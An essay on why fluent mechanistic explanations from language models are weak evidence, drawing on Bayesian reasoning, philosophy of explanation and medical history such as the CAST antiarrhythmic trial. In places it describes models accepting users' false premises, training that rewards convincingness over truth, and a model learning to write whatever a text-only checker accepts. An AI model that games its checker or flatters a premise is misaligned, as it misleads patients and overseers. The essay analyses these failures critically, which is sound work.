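# Why fluent mechanistic explanations from AI models are weak evidence of truth

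## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what would make it evidence?

A mechanistic explanation describes how a cause produces an effect through a series of intermediate steps. A medical textbook, for example, explains how a drug lowers cholesterol by naming the parts involved and what each part does to the next. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write such explanations for almost any cause and effect a user names, and the results are usually clear and well organised. A reader who finishes a clear explanation is likely to think its conclusion more probable than before. How far that is justified depends on how often the model would have written an equally clear explanation for a false conclusion.

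Suppose a user asks a model why drinking coffee every day raises blood pressure over the years, and the model gives this explanation. Caffeine blocks the body's receptors for adenosine, a molecule that helps regulate circulation. Adenosine then builds up in the blood and stimulates other receptors, which makes the sympathetic nervous system (the "fight or flight" nerves) more active. Adrenaline-like hormones increase, the small arteries tighten, and the heart has to pump against greater resistance, so blood pressure rises.

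A second user asks the same model why drinking coffee every day lowers blood pressure over the years. The model answers that coffee is rich in chlorogenic acid, a plant compound that inhibits an enzyme that makes reactive oxygen molecules. With fewer of these molecules, the lining of the arteries works better, more nitric oxide is available to relax the vessel walls, and blood pressure falls.

The exchange is invented, but it uses real physiology. The first answer follows a causal chain set out in *The Effects of Caffeine on Blood Platelets and the Cardiovascular System*, and most of the second comes from *Chlorogenic Acid's Role in Metabolic Health*. In *Coffee and Arterial Hypertension*, Surma and Oparil (2021) describe both kinds of mechanism and note that caffeine alone can raise or lower blood pressure, depending on which adenosine receptors it blocks.

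Drinking the same amount of coffee over the same years cannot both raise and lower the same people's average blood pressure. At least one of the two users therefore asked a question with a false premise, or untrue assumption. Someone who asks "Why does X cause Y?" assumes that X causes Y and asks only how. If daily coffee has no lasting effect on blood pressure, both questions had a false premise, and neither user could tell from the answers.

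### The claim, the story and the observations

It is easy to confuse a claim, the mechanism proposed to explain it, and the observations that support or fail to support either one. For example, the claim might be that daily coffee raises blood pressure, and the proposed mechanism that caffeine tightens the arteries.

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. When one neuron signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second, which changes the second cell's voltage. If someone draws a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the activities the arrows stand for, and an arrow for which nobody can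 name an activity is a gap in the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition, now widely adopted, which drops the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once or unreliably. The stricter definition suits this report better because a claim like "coffee raises blood pressure" is about what regularly happens.

An explanation can meet this description and be wrong. Machamer and colleagues say explicitly that a mechanistic explanation makes a thing intelligible whether or not it is correct, because the sense of understanding comes from seeing how the steps would lead to the result. In one of their examples, from the 1950s, biologists did not yet know how a cell puts amino acids in the right order to build a protein. James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA contained holes whose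 shapes depended on the chemical bases around them. Each amino acid would drop into the hole that fitted it, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond. The proposal had parts, gave each one a role, and agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and biologists found that the base sequences of this RNA were very similar from one species to another, even where the DNA was very different. RNA that uniform was unlikely to have the variety of holes needed to make so many different proteins. Biologists discovered this problem by comparing sequences across species, and could not have discovered it by rereading the proposal.

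The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists correctness and intelligibility as separate norms for a mechanistic explanation. Knowing the explanation means knowing how the thing actually works, not just how it might have worked. The encyclopedia also warns against confusing a mechanism, which is out in the world, with a description of it, which is what a language model supplies.

Mechanistic reasoning means inferring an action's outcome from what is known about the steps between them. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, describes it as an inferential chain, or web, that links a treatment to an outcome patients care about. He argues that descriptions of mechanisms, even true ones, are not evidence by themselves, but become evidence when someone infers the outcome from all the relevant mechanisms and from knowledge of how each behaves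 when a doctor or patient intervenes.

The word "all" matters in the coffee example. Even if every step of the first answer is accurate, it leaves out chlorogenic acid and the body's adjustment to caffeine. Surma and Oparil report that people who regularly drink two or three cups a day develop a tolerance, which they offer as the reason caffeine does not raise blood pressure in habitual drinkers. A reader could check each sentence of the model's answer against the literature, find no error, and still come away with a false belief about daily coffee because of the missing step. The second answer has the same weakness because it omits caffeine.

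An observation can be evidence about a step in the explanation or about the claim itself. A laboratory finding that caffeine blocks adenosine receptors supports a step. To support the claim, someone has to measure blood pressure in people who drink coffee and people who do not. Such measurements give a more complicated picture than either answer. In a pooled analysis that Surma and Oparil describe, 200 to 300 milligrams of caffeine, or about two cups of coffee, raised systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by about 8 mmHg in people with hypertension, and the rise lasted at least three hours. Studies that ran for two weeks found no increase. Surma and Oparil conclude that one to three cups a day do not harm blood pressure in most people.

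Palatini (2026), in *Debating coffee and hypertension*, reports less reassuring results from his own group's study of 1,107 young people with mild hypertension, in which 53.1% of coffee drinkers developed sustained hypertension, compared with 43.9% of abstainers. He also cites a pooled analysis of 13 cohort studies that found no link between habitual coffee and hypertension, and a more recent one in which heavy consumption was associated with a 7% lower risk. The findings may differ partly because some people break down caffeine more slowly than others. Palatini reports that among participants with a gene variant that slows this breakdown, heavy drinkers developed hypertension at three times the rate of abstainers, while among those without it, heavy drinkers developed it at about a third of the abstainers' rate. Stein, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle Changes for the Treatment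 of Hypertension*, a review from November 2026, still caution that a single dose of caffeine and a coffee habit have different effects.

Researchers have not fully settled the question, and they disagree mostly about cohorts, doses and genes. Everyone knew of both mechanisms throughout. A claim can also be secure while its mechanism is unknown. Howick points out that people took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain.

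### What the story adds

A good explanation can still be evidence, but judging its worth requires two quantities. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that are true, before considering any explanation of a particular claim. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies both to the output of generative AI, taking as the observation that somebody has judged the output convincing. The paper strictly separates this judgment from whether the output is true, since a reader can see that an output has been judged convincing but usually cannot see whether it is true.

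In a made-up example, 20 of 100 claims about diet and blood pressure are true, so the base rate is one in five. A model writes an explanation for each claim, and a reader finds the explanation convincing for 18 of the 20 true claims and 72 of the 80 false ones. Both rates are nine in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Of the 90 claims with convincing explanations, 18 are true, which is one in five, the same as the base rate.

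Now suppose the model is worse at explaining false claims, or the reader is harder to convince, so that only 36 of the 80 false claims get a convincing explanation. The likelihood ratio rises to 2 (90% divided by 45%). Of the 54 claims with convincing explanations, 18 are true, so a convincing explanation raises the chance that a claim is true from one in five to one in three. That is a real gain but still weak evidence, because a reader who believed every convincing explanation would be wrong twice as often as right. The lack of a convincing explanation is more informative in this case, since only 2 of the 46 claims without one are true. A model's failure to produce a convincing explanation can therefore be stronger evidence than its success, provided that it sometimes fails.

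An explanation that is weak evidence should change belief only a little, but it can still be useful. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that output with a likelihood ratio near 1 can be extremely useful for generating hypotheses. For example, the chlorogenic acid story could lead a researcher to run a trial. Howick warns about mechanistic reasoning but holds that it can support a treatment on its own when its quality is high enough.

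A model's answer and its explanation are separate pieces of evidence, each with its own likelihood ratio. If a user asks neutrally whether daily coffee affects blood pressure and the model says it does not, that answer may be some evidence, since the model has learned from a great deal of medical writing. The physiology that follows adds support only if the model writes physiology of that quality more often when its answer is right than when it is wrong. If the user instead asks *why* coffee raises blood pressure, the claim comes from the user, and the model may have accepted it without judging whether it is true. The explanation is then evidence for the claim only to the extent that the model tends to refuse, or to give a worse explanation, when a premise is false.

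### Explanations of the world, and who relies on them

This report is about models' explanations of the world: of blood pressure, proteins, prices, or why a bridge fell down. Models also explain their own reasoning, and a separate literature, which includes *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), asks whether those explanations are faithful, meaning whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. A model might faithfully report that it relied on the chlorogenic acid story and be wrong about coffee, or be right about coffee but give a tidied-up account of how it reached its answer. This report focuses on whether explanations are true of the world because that is what someone deciding whether to drink less coffee needs to know.

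Patients are the largest group in this position. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *This Treatment Works, Right?* that patients increasingly take medical questions straight to language models, and their experiment is fairly similar to the coffee exchange. They gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials, asked about the same treatment in opposite ways, such as whether it works and whether it does not work, and required a rationale with each answer. Another AI model then recorded which way the evidence pointed according to each answer. The two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they asked it once each way. In four-turn conversations, where the patient kept pressing one view, the figures were 78.4% and 70.7%.

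These gaps are modest, much smaller than the invented exchange might suggest. But the models were given the trial results, which a patient at home may not supply, and most of the questions asked whether a treatment worked or was safe, so the model was free to say no. The first figure may be more troubling, because nearly a quarter of the paired answers disagreed even when the question had not changed, and each of those answers came with a rationale.

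Scientists use models to suggest hypotheses and draft accounts of results, and they read accounts drafted by other people's models. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers mistook 32% of the abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. The experiment tested whether experts could tell where an abstract came from, not whether its findings were true. But it suggests that a model can write an abstract that reads to an expert like a sound study when no study exists.

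An overseer is a person or AI system that must decide whether to accept a model's answer, such as an engineer reviewing a proposed fix or a second model grading the first one's output. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), the overseers are AI models that judge answers to questions about images. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the candidate answers, 84 correct and 96 incorrect, along with explanations designed to give coherent support to each answer, right or wrong. A judge in that experiment can at least look at the image. Oversight is harder when the model has more information than the overseer, about a drug interaction or a fault in a large program, for example, and the overseer has no quick way to test the answer. Such an overseer relies on the explanation most heavily and is least able to notice a step that the model left out.

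## How much should a convincing explanation change one's mind?

Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9, because claims like it are true once for every nine times they are false. A reader who finds an explanation of the claim convincing should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

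odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing if true) ÷ P(convincing if false)

Kamitani and Shirakawa base their argument on the denominator of this fraction. The numerator is usually close to 1, since a competent writer can make a true claim sound plausible. The denominator can be almost anything, so it largely determines how much evidence the explanation provides. A fluent generator raises the denominator, because developers train language models to produce text like the text people write and then adjust them towards answers that people rate highly. Neither step requires the text to be true. As the denominator approaches the numerator, the ratio approaches 1 and the explanation provides less evidence.

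Kamitani and Shirakawa work through an example from neuroscience. A volunteer looks at a picture in a brain scanner, software extracts some of the picture's features from the brain activity, and an image generator turns those features into a new picture. The generator has learned what photographs look like, so its pictures look realistic even when the brain activity contributes very little. Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so if a reconstruction had a 10% chance of being genuine beforehand, seeing that it looks realistic raises the chance to 10.5%.

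They then have the evaluator use the picture to pick out the image the volunteer saw from 100 candidates, instead of judging whether the picture looks realistic. A genuine reconstruction succeeds perhaps 90% of the time, while a spurious one succeeds only by luck, 1% of the time. The ratio is now 90, and passing the test raises the same 10% to 91%. Asking whether an explanation reads like sound physiology is similar to asking whether the picture looks realistic. A harder test would be whether someone could use the explanation to predict which of many possible results a new trial will find.

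These percentages are suppositions, but in one measured case an apparently hard test turned out to be easy. Kamitani, Shirakawa and three colleagues reanalysed a published reconstruction study and found that pictures built from one set of decoded features looked substantially different from the originals. Yet when they used the same features to compare each picture with the true image and one alternative, they could still identify the true image about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they compared pixels instead, accuracy dropped almost to chance. The features had shaped the pictures, so the test based on them mostly confirmed that the software's output was consistent with its own input.

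Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the gap between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they actually have. In their illustration, an observer imagines that a convincing output is one hit among a million possibilities, which would give a likelihood ratio of 900,000. But the generator produces something convincing once in every 50 attempts even when the claim is false, so the ratio is actually 45. The million is a guess about how observers think, though the ratio of 45 does not depend on it. They accept that a competent evaluator would measure the chance rate rather than assume it.

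### Choosing the best of many attempts

Even a ratio of 45 holds only for a single attempt. People who use language models often ask again, reword the question or try another model, and keep the answer they like best. If each attempt independently has probability g of producing a convincing explanation for a false claim, the probability that at least one of m attempts does so is 1 − (1 − g)^m. With g at 0.02, making 20 attempts instead of one raises this probability from 0.02 to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33.

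Kamitani and Shirakawa keep the probability for a true claim at 0.9, so the ratio falls from 45 to about 2.7. This simplifies a little, because a true claim would also benefit from twenty attempts. Allowing for that raises the 0.9 almost to 1 and the ratio to about 3, still far below 45. After about 35 attempts, a false claim is more likely than not to have a convincing explanation.

The table shows how far each of these ratios should move readers who start from different places.

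| Chance the claim is true before reading | Ratio 1.06 (looks realistic) | Ratio 2.7 (best of 20 attempts) | Ratio 45 (one attempt) | Ratio 90 (picked from 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 31% | 48% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 23% | 83% | 91% |
| 50% | 51% | 73% | 98% | 99% |

A language model explaining a false claim about diet probably succeeds far more often than once in 50 attempts, so a little selection removes most of the evidence. In the earlier diet example, the ratio was 2 (90% divided by 45%). Keeping the better of two independent attempts lowers it to 1.4, and keeping the best of four lowers it to 1.1. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

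Real attempts are somewhat correlated because a model tends to repeat itself, which slows the fall. The same correlation also weakens the opposite strategy of asking many times and counting how often the answers agree. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that if results have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, a hundred of them are equivalent to about nine independent results, and no number of them is equivalent to more than ten.

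### Why polishing adds nothing

A model can also improve a single explanation by smoothing the prose, filling in a missing step or adding technical terms. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that this cannot add any information about whether the claim is true. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that applies to a chain in which the world affects some data, a writer turns the data into a text, and a reader judges the text. Each step can lose information about the world, but later steps cannot add any.

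If a summary of a small coffee trial would have read the same whether or not coffee raises blood pressure over the years, a model that rewrites it receives the same words in either case and so produces the same range of rewrites. The rewrite therefore can't help a reader work out whether coffee raises blood pressure. If the summary did give slight evidence for one answer, the best possible rewrite would only preserve that evidence.

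The theorem applies only if the text depends only on the data and the judgement depends only on the text. A writer who looks up a second trial, runs a calculation on new measurements or calls the researchers adds information, so the new text may deserve more belief than the old one. A language model also draws on its training text, so its rewrite can contain facts that were missing from the summary, though no more information about coffee than the summary and the training text contained together.

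Polishing an explanation can also do harm, because readers sometimes get useful information from poor writing. If false claims tend to come with clumsy explanations, clumsy writing is a sign that a claim may be false. A model that makes every explanation equally smooth removes that sign, and a second model that grades only the polished text can't recover it.

### Inference to the best explanation

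These points may seem to discredit ordinary reasoning too, since scientists and detectives often believe things because they explain the facts well. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the example of an astronomer who sees that a star's light is shifted towards red and infers that the star is moving away, because that would best explain the shift. He adds that people should infer the best explanation only "when the best one is sufficiently good".

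Lipton distinguishes two senses of the "best" explanation. It can be the likeliest, meaning the one most probably true, or the loveliest, meaning the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but hardly lovely. Lipton argues that inference to the best explanation is an interesting theory only if it means that scientists treat loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and he includes information about mechanisms among the things that make an explanation lovely. He also asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" and admits that nobody has shown why loveliness should be a guide to likeliness.

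Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that training language models on what people find compelling favours lovely explanations over likely ones. If so, the loveliness of an explanation has become a less reliable guide to its likeliness. A detailed, orderly account consistent with the known facts used to take effort and knowledge to write, and few people would have made that effort for a false claim picked at random.

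Someone who asks a model why coffee raises blood pressure has a more basic problem. Unlike the astronomer, who measured the red shift before looking for its cause, the user has not established that there is an effect to explain. Even a firm believer in inference to the best explanation would not conclude that an effect exists because an account of it is lovely. The dispute matters more when the fact is secure, as when a bridge has collapsed and a model offers a reason.

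In that situation the reader faces what Bas van Fraassen called the problem of the bad lot. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* describes the objection as the claim that people can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and all of those may be false. If there is a 30% chance that the truth is among an engineer's three theories of the collapse, the best of the three cannot have more than a 30% chance of being true, however clearly it beats the others. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen wrote of his disdain for "the illusory peace that satisfying (!) explanations bring".

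Lipton replied that we can always compare a theory with its negation, one of which must be true. Dellsén answers with the example of a householder who finds the lock broken and the furniture overturned. "Someone broke in" explains the mess, while "nobody broke in" explains nothing, so by this test any theory would be judged better than its negation. Lipton also argued that anyone who can rank theories reliably must also tend to come up with the true one. Dellsén rejects this too. Whatever its merits for scientists, the argument gives little help to readers who find true and false explanations about equally impressive, because they cannot rank them reliably.

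Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, defends the method differently. He argues that a form of inference is not at fault when people apply it to poor explanations, just as a valid deduction is not at fault when its premises are false. That may answer the objection to the method, but the reader still has to find out whether the explanations are any good. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, comes closer to a practical rule. He would allow the inference only to someone who has justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which means that it comes fairly late in an inquiry. A user who asks a model one "why" question and reads one answer is at the very beginning of an inquiry and has only one explanation to consider.

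Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models propose hypotheses, as scientists do, but don't test them unless someone connects them to other systems that can. That exception matters now that many models can search, run code and work as agents, but a model with these tools may not have used them to check a particular explanation.

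### Does being explanatory count for anything?

The most direct challenge comes from Roche and Sober, who argue in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* that when a person already has an observation, learning that a hypothesis would explain it, if true, should not change their confidence in the hypothesis. They hold that P(H given O and E) = P(H given O), where H is the hypothesis, O is the observation and E is the statement that H would explain O if both were true.

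Roche and Sober's main example is smoking. Lange (2023) discusses a version with numbers in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*. In a large random sample of people over 50, 30% used to smoke heavily. Among those who developed lung cancer after 50, the figure is 70%. Joe, who was not in the sample, has lung cancer, so there is about a 70% chance that he smoked heavily. Somebody then adds that if Joe did smoke, his smoking would explain his cancer. This rules out the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Roche and Sober say that the estimate for Joe should stay at 70%, because it comes from the frequencies, which have not changed.

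They do not deny that the causal question matters. Persuading people to stop smoking will reduce cancer cases if smoking causes cancer, but not if Fisher was right. But they claim that calling a hypothesis explanatory or lovely adds no support beyond what the observations already give it.

Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, replies that the relevance of the frequencies to Joe depends on an explanation. If smoking and cancer had no causal connection, the 70% would be a fluke that we shouldn't expect to continue with Joe, and his chance of having smoked would go back to 30%. So learning that there is a causal connection, whether smoking causes cancer or something else causes both, makes the data more informative about him. Climenhaga accepts that this effect shrinks as the sample grows, since a very large sample leaves little doubt that the connection is real.

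Lange similarly argues that the estimate for Joe is 70% only because the reader assumes that Joe smokes, or does not, for the same sorts of reasons as people in the sample. If Joe were an extraterrestrial in a distant galaxy, a survey of human smokers would be no guide to him. Lange concludes that explanation can matter in its own right even though it always works through background beliefs. McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, argue that an explanation can leave a probability unchanged while making it more resilient, meaning less likely to move when new evidence arrives. Roche and Sober answered them in *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014) and defended two stronger versions of their own thesis in a later paper.

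The argument is not settled, and Climenhaga seems right that data and causal beliefs support each other. But his reply and Lange's are about whether a causal connection exists, or what a person already has reason to believe about causes. Neither of them treats a good description alone as evidence of a connection. A model's account of how tar damages lung cells would help with Joe's case only if the account were itself evidence of a real connection, which again depends on how readily the model would have described a connection that does not exist.

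### More detail, less probability

The detail that makes a mechanistic explanation satisfying also makes it less likely to be true. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) gives the example of a man carrying red roses. One explanation is that he wants to surprise his girlfriend. A longer one is that he wanted to surprise her, bought theatre tickets, remembered that she loathes Euripides, could not get a refund, and had only enough cash left for the cheapest flowers in the shop. The longer story explains much better why he has roses rather than a gold ring, but it is less probable because it includes everything in the short story and more.

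Under probability theory, two claims cannot both be true more often than either one is true. People often judge a combination more probable than one of its parts, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the "conjunction fallacy". A detailed story encourages this mistake because each new detail makes the whole easier to picture.

The caffeine explanation of high blood pressure has about seven steps. If each step had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance that the whole chain held would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. A reader who checked any one step and found it sound might easily assume the whole chain was sound.

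The low probability applies to the whole chain of steps, not to the claim it supports. Coffee might raise blood pressure through some other mechanism, so finding a wrong step is a reason to drop the explanation but only sometimes the claim. Detail also helps anyone who intends to check the explanation, because a vague one gives them nothing to test.

Lipton thinks that hypotheses that specify a mechanism tend to be better supported. Gijsbers disagrees and asks whether a plane is more likely to have crashed because a terrorist leader wanted it to or because seven rusted screws broke in the left wing. The screws supply a mechanism, but we would need crash statistics to tell which explanation is more probable. Both may be partly right. A scientist who can name every step has often observed some of them, in which case the detail reflects that work. An investigator who has found the rusted screws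 has evidence that a model lacks when it writes about them.

### When an explanation deserves more weight

The argument is weaker when the explainer knows more than the reader. By the data-processing inequality, a text can't contain more information about whether a claim is true than its writer had, but a language model was trained on far more medical writing than most patients will ever read. If a model asked a neutral question endorsed 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise the probability of a claim from 10% to 31%. This is useful evidence, but the reader would get all of it from a "yes" without an explanation.

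A study by Chacón Sartori suggests that a model's explanation also deserves more trust when the model has access to measurements of what it is explaining. The study tested language models on two technical jobs, making compiled programs run better and choosing the settings for training a machine-learning system. The explanations were coherent in both. In the job where the causes of success were harder to observe, the models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other job, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the actions succeeded. The combined difference of 61 points has a wide margin of error, from 33 to 91, and the study covered only two jobs.

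An explanation can also help readers use what they already know. Roche and Sober note that probability theory usually assumes people see every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real person does. A driver may know that a bridge can bear 10 tonnes, that his lorry weighs 7 and that its load weighs 4, and still need somebody to add the numbers. He is right to change his mind without any new observation, because he can check the sum himself. Mathematical proofs work the same way. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that when a computer can check a proof, the chance of a false one passing is close to zero, provided the formal statement means what people think it means. Physiological explanations can rarely be checked this way, because an account with no false step can still leave out something decisive, as the caffeine story left out tolerance.

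The likelihood ratio also depends on the reader. Its denominator is smaller for a cardiologist who rejects most false explanations of blood pressure than for a patient who accepts nearly all of them, so the same explanation can be fair evidence for the cardiologist and almost none for the patient. An evaluator who measures the ratio with one group of readers, or on one kind of claim, cannot assume it holds for another.

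As models improve, Kamitani and Shirakawa expect convincing output to become a better sign of truth only if training rewards truth, using a check that the model cannot learn to pass by appearance alone. If the check is another model that reads only the text, a system trained against it for long enough will learn to write what the checker accepts.

Convincing explanations would gain the most value as evidence if models often declined to explain false claims. If a model gave convincing explanations for 90% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, and said of the other false ones that the effect was doubtful or absent, the likelihood ratio would be 9. A convincing explanation would then raise a claim's probability from 10% to 50%. Researchers can measure how often a given model declines in this way, but a reader who does not know the figure has little reason to assume it is high.

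## What happened when medicine trusted a good mechanism?

Doctors have often adopted a treatment because they could explain how it would work, and only later tested it in a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the treatment or to a placebo or older care. Medicine therefore has a record of how convincing explanations held up when tested. Experts wrote these explanations, usually with evidence for many of the steps, so they ought to be more reliable than a paragraph that a language model writes on request. Some still led doctors to give many patients treatments that did nothing or caused harm.

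### Suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which the main pumping chambers contract too early. Most patients do not notice them, but cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s had good reasons to worry. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, even when researchers allowed for how badly the heart was damaged. *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman, 2015) also describes patients who happened to be wearing portable heart monitors when they died. The recordings showed that an extra beat sometimes set off a fast, erratic rhythm, which then turned into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood. A cardiologist writing in 1984 estimated that about 80% of sudden deaths began with such a rhythm.

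The drugs encainide and flecainide block the channels that carry sodium into heart cells. They suppress extra beats very well, as any doctor could confirm in a patient with a monitor. Fewer extra beats were expected to set off fewer dangerous rhythms, and so fewer patients would die. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the suppression of extra beats as a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, and approved both drugs without proof that they saved lives. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them by April 1989.

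The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the last step. The investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats but few or no symptoms. One of the three trial drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the main comparison, in which half took the drug that had worked for them and half took a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the first results. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo,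 a death rate about 2.4 times as high on the drugs.

Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug, which makes it unusually easy to see which link in the explanation failed. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent deaths. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a possible reason. Blocking sodium channels also slows the electrical signal as it crosses the heart, and a slow signal can more easily circle through damaged muscle and excite the same tissue repeatedly. If so, the action that suppressed the extra beats also made a fatal rhythm more likely, and the original explanation left out this effect, much as the caffeine story left out tolerance. Lane and Tinker add that poor blood supply or a build-up of the drug may have contributed.

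A second trial compared moricizine, the third drug in the original trial, with placebo and found similar results. Another trial tested d-sotalol, which acts on potassium channels instead, in heart-attack survivors with weakened hearts. Of the patients on the drug, 5.0% died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

Doctors had little chance of noticing the danger in ordinary practice. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that the drug companies already had records on more than 3,000 patients taking encainide or flecainide, and that these showed no sign of so serious an effect. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without taking any drug, so a doctor whose patient died could reasonably blame the disease. Only a comparison with similar patients on placebo revealed the extra deaths.

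The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is much less certain. Howick repeats an estimate that they killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with US death rates and could not confirm a toll that large. Deaths from coronary artery disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales peaked, and 103 in 1990, after the trial. They calculated that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have visibly changed this trend. If all 200,000 users had run the same extra risk as the trial's patients, about 9,000 more of them would have died in ten months. Deaths on that scale did not show up, so the typical user was probably in less danger than the typical trial patient. A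 smaller toll could still have gone unnoticed in national death rates.

### Hormones and the heart

Hormone replacement therapy had more evidence in its favour. In Howick's account of the mechanism, oestrogen first binds to receptors on various cells. This was supposed to reduce fats in the blood, widen the blood vessels and make clots less likely, and so prevent heart attacks and strokes. Researchers had also followed 2,656 women who took hormones and 3,437 who did not for ten years or more, and the users had lower death rates from every cause except cancer. Other studies gave similar results, and by the 1990s hormone treatments were among the most commonly prescribed medicines in the United States.

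The users in these studies, or their doctors, had chosen hormones, and they differed from the non-users in other ways. The researchers noticed that women who did not take hormones were more likely to die by homicide. Oestrogen can't prevent homicide, so the two groups must have been living in different circumstances, which could also have affected their hearts.

In 2002 the investigators of the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, reported that women who took hormones had higher risks of coronary heart disease, stroke and breast cancer than women who took a placebo. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) cites a less alarming 2015 review of the evidence, which found that hormones had no effect on deaths from heart disease, stroke or cancer, or on deaths overall. The trial's investigators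 concluded that women should not take hormones to prevent chronic disease.

The failed link is harder to identify here than in the heart-drug case. The step about clotting was wrong at least for tablets, since oestrogen taken by mouth makes clots in the veins more likely. Some researchers have defended the rest of the mechanism with the "timing hypothesis", which holds that hormones protect the heart only in women aged about 50 to 59. Many of the women in the trial were over 60, so the hypothesis would reconcile the trial with the earlier studies. Howick notes that many people question the hypothesis, and that even if it is true, the trial showed that hormones are likely to harm women over 60.

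The timing hypothesis may be correct, and it can be tested in younger women, but its history is a reason for caution about explanations in general. Before the trial, researchers used the mechanism to explain why hormones protected the heart. After the trial, they could add a condition about age and explain both the protection and the harm. The physiology could fit either result, so its fit with the first was weaker evidence than it seemed.

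### Injections, operations and babies' sleep

Procedures are harder to test than pills because patients usually know whether they have had one, and the attention and expectation may make them feel better. The strictest control is sham surgery, in which the surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the step that is supposed to help. Investigators used a close equivalent to test steroid injections for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spine that can press on nerves and cause leg pain. Steroids reduce inflammation, so injecting them next to the irritated nerves seemed a sensible way to relieve the pain. Use of these injections in the United States grew by 271% between 1994 and 2001.

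Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise the trial, which involved 441 patients. Half were injected with a steroid mixed with a local anaesthetic and half with the anaesthetic alone. Six weeks later the two groups differed by one point on a disability scale and by 0.2 points in their pain ratings, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The mistaken step in the explanation was that the steroid was the active ingredient. A doctor who gave the full injection and saw the patient improve could not have discovered this, because patients given only the anaesthetic improved about as much.

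The reasoning behind one common knee operation is even easier to picture. If a scan shows a torn meniscus, the pad of cartilage inside the knee, trimming the torn part ought to help. By one estimate, surgeons in the United States did this more than 465,000 times a year. Investigators compared the operation with physical therapy in patients who had both a tear and arthritis. After six months, the groups differed by only 2.4 points on a scale of physical function, and the margin of error included zero. This is weaker evidence against the mechanism than a comparison with a sham operation would give. It suggests that these patients could reasonably try physical therapy first, but not that trimming the cartilage does nothing.

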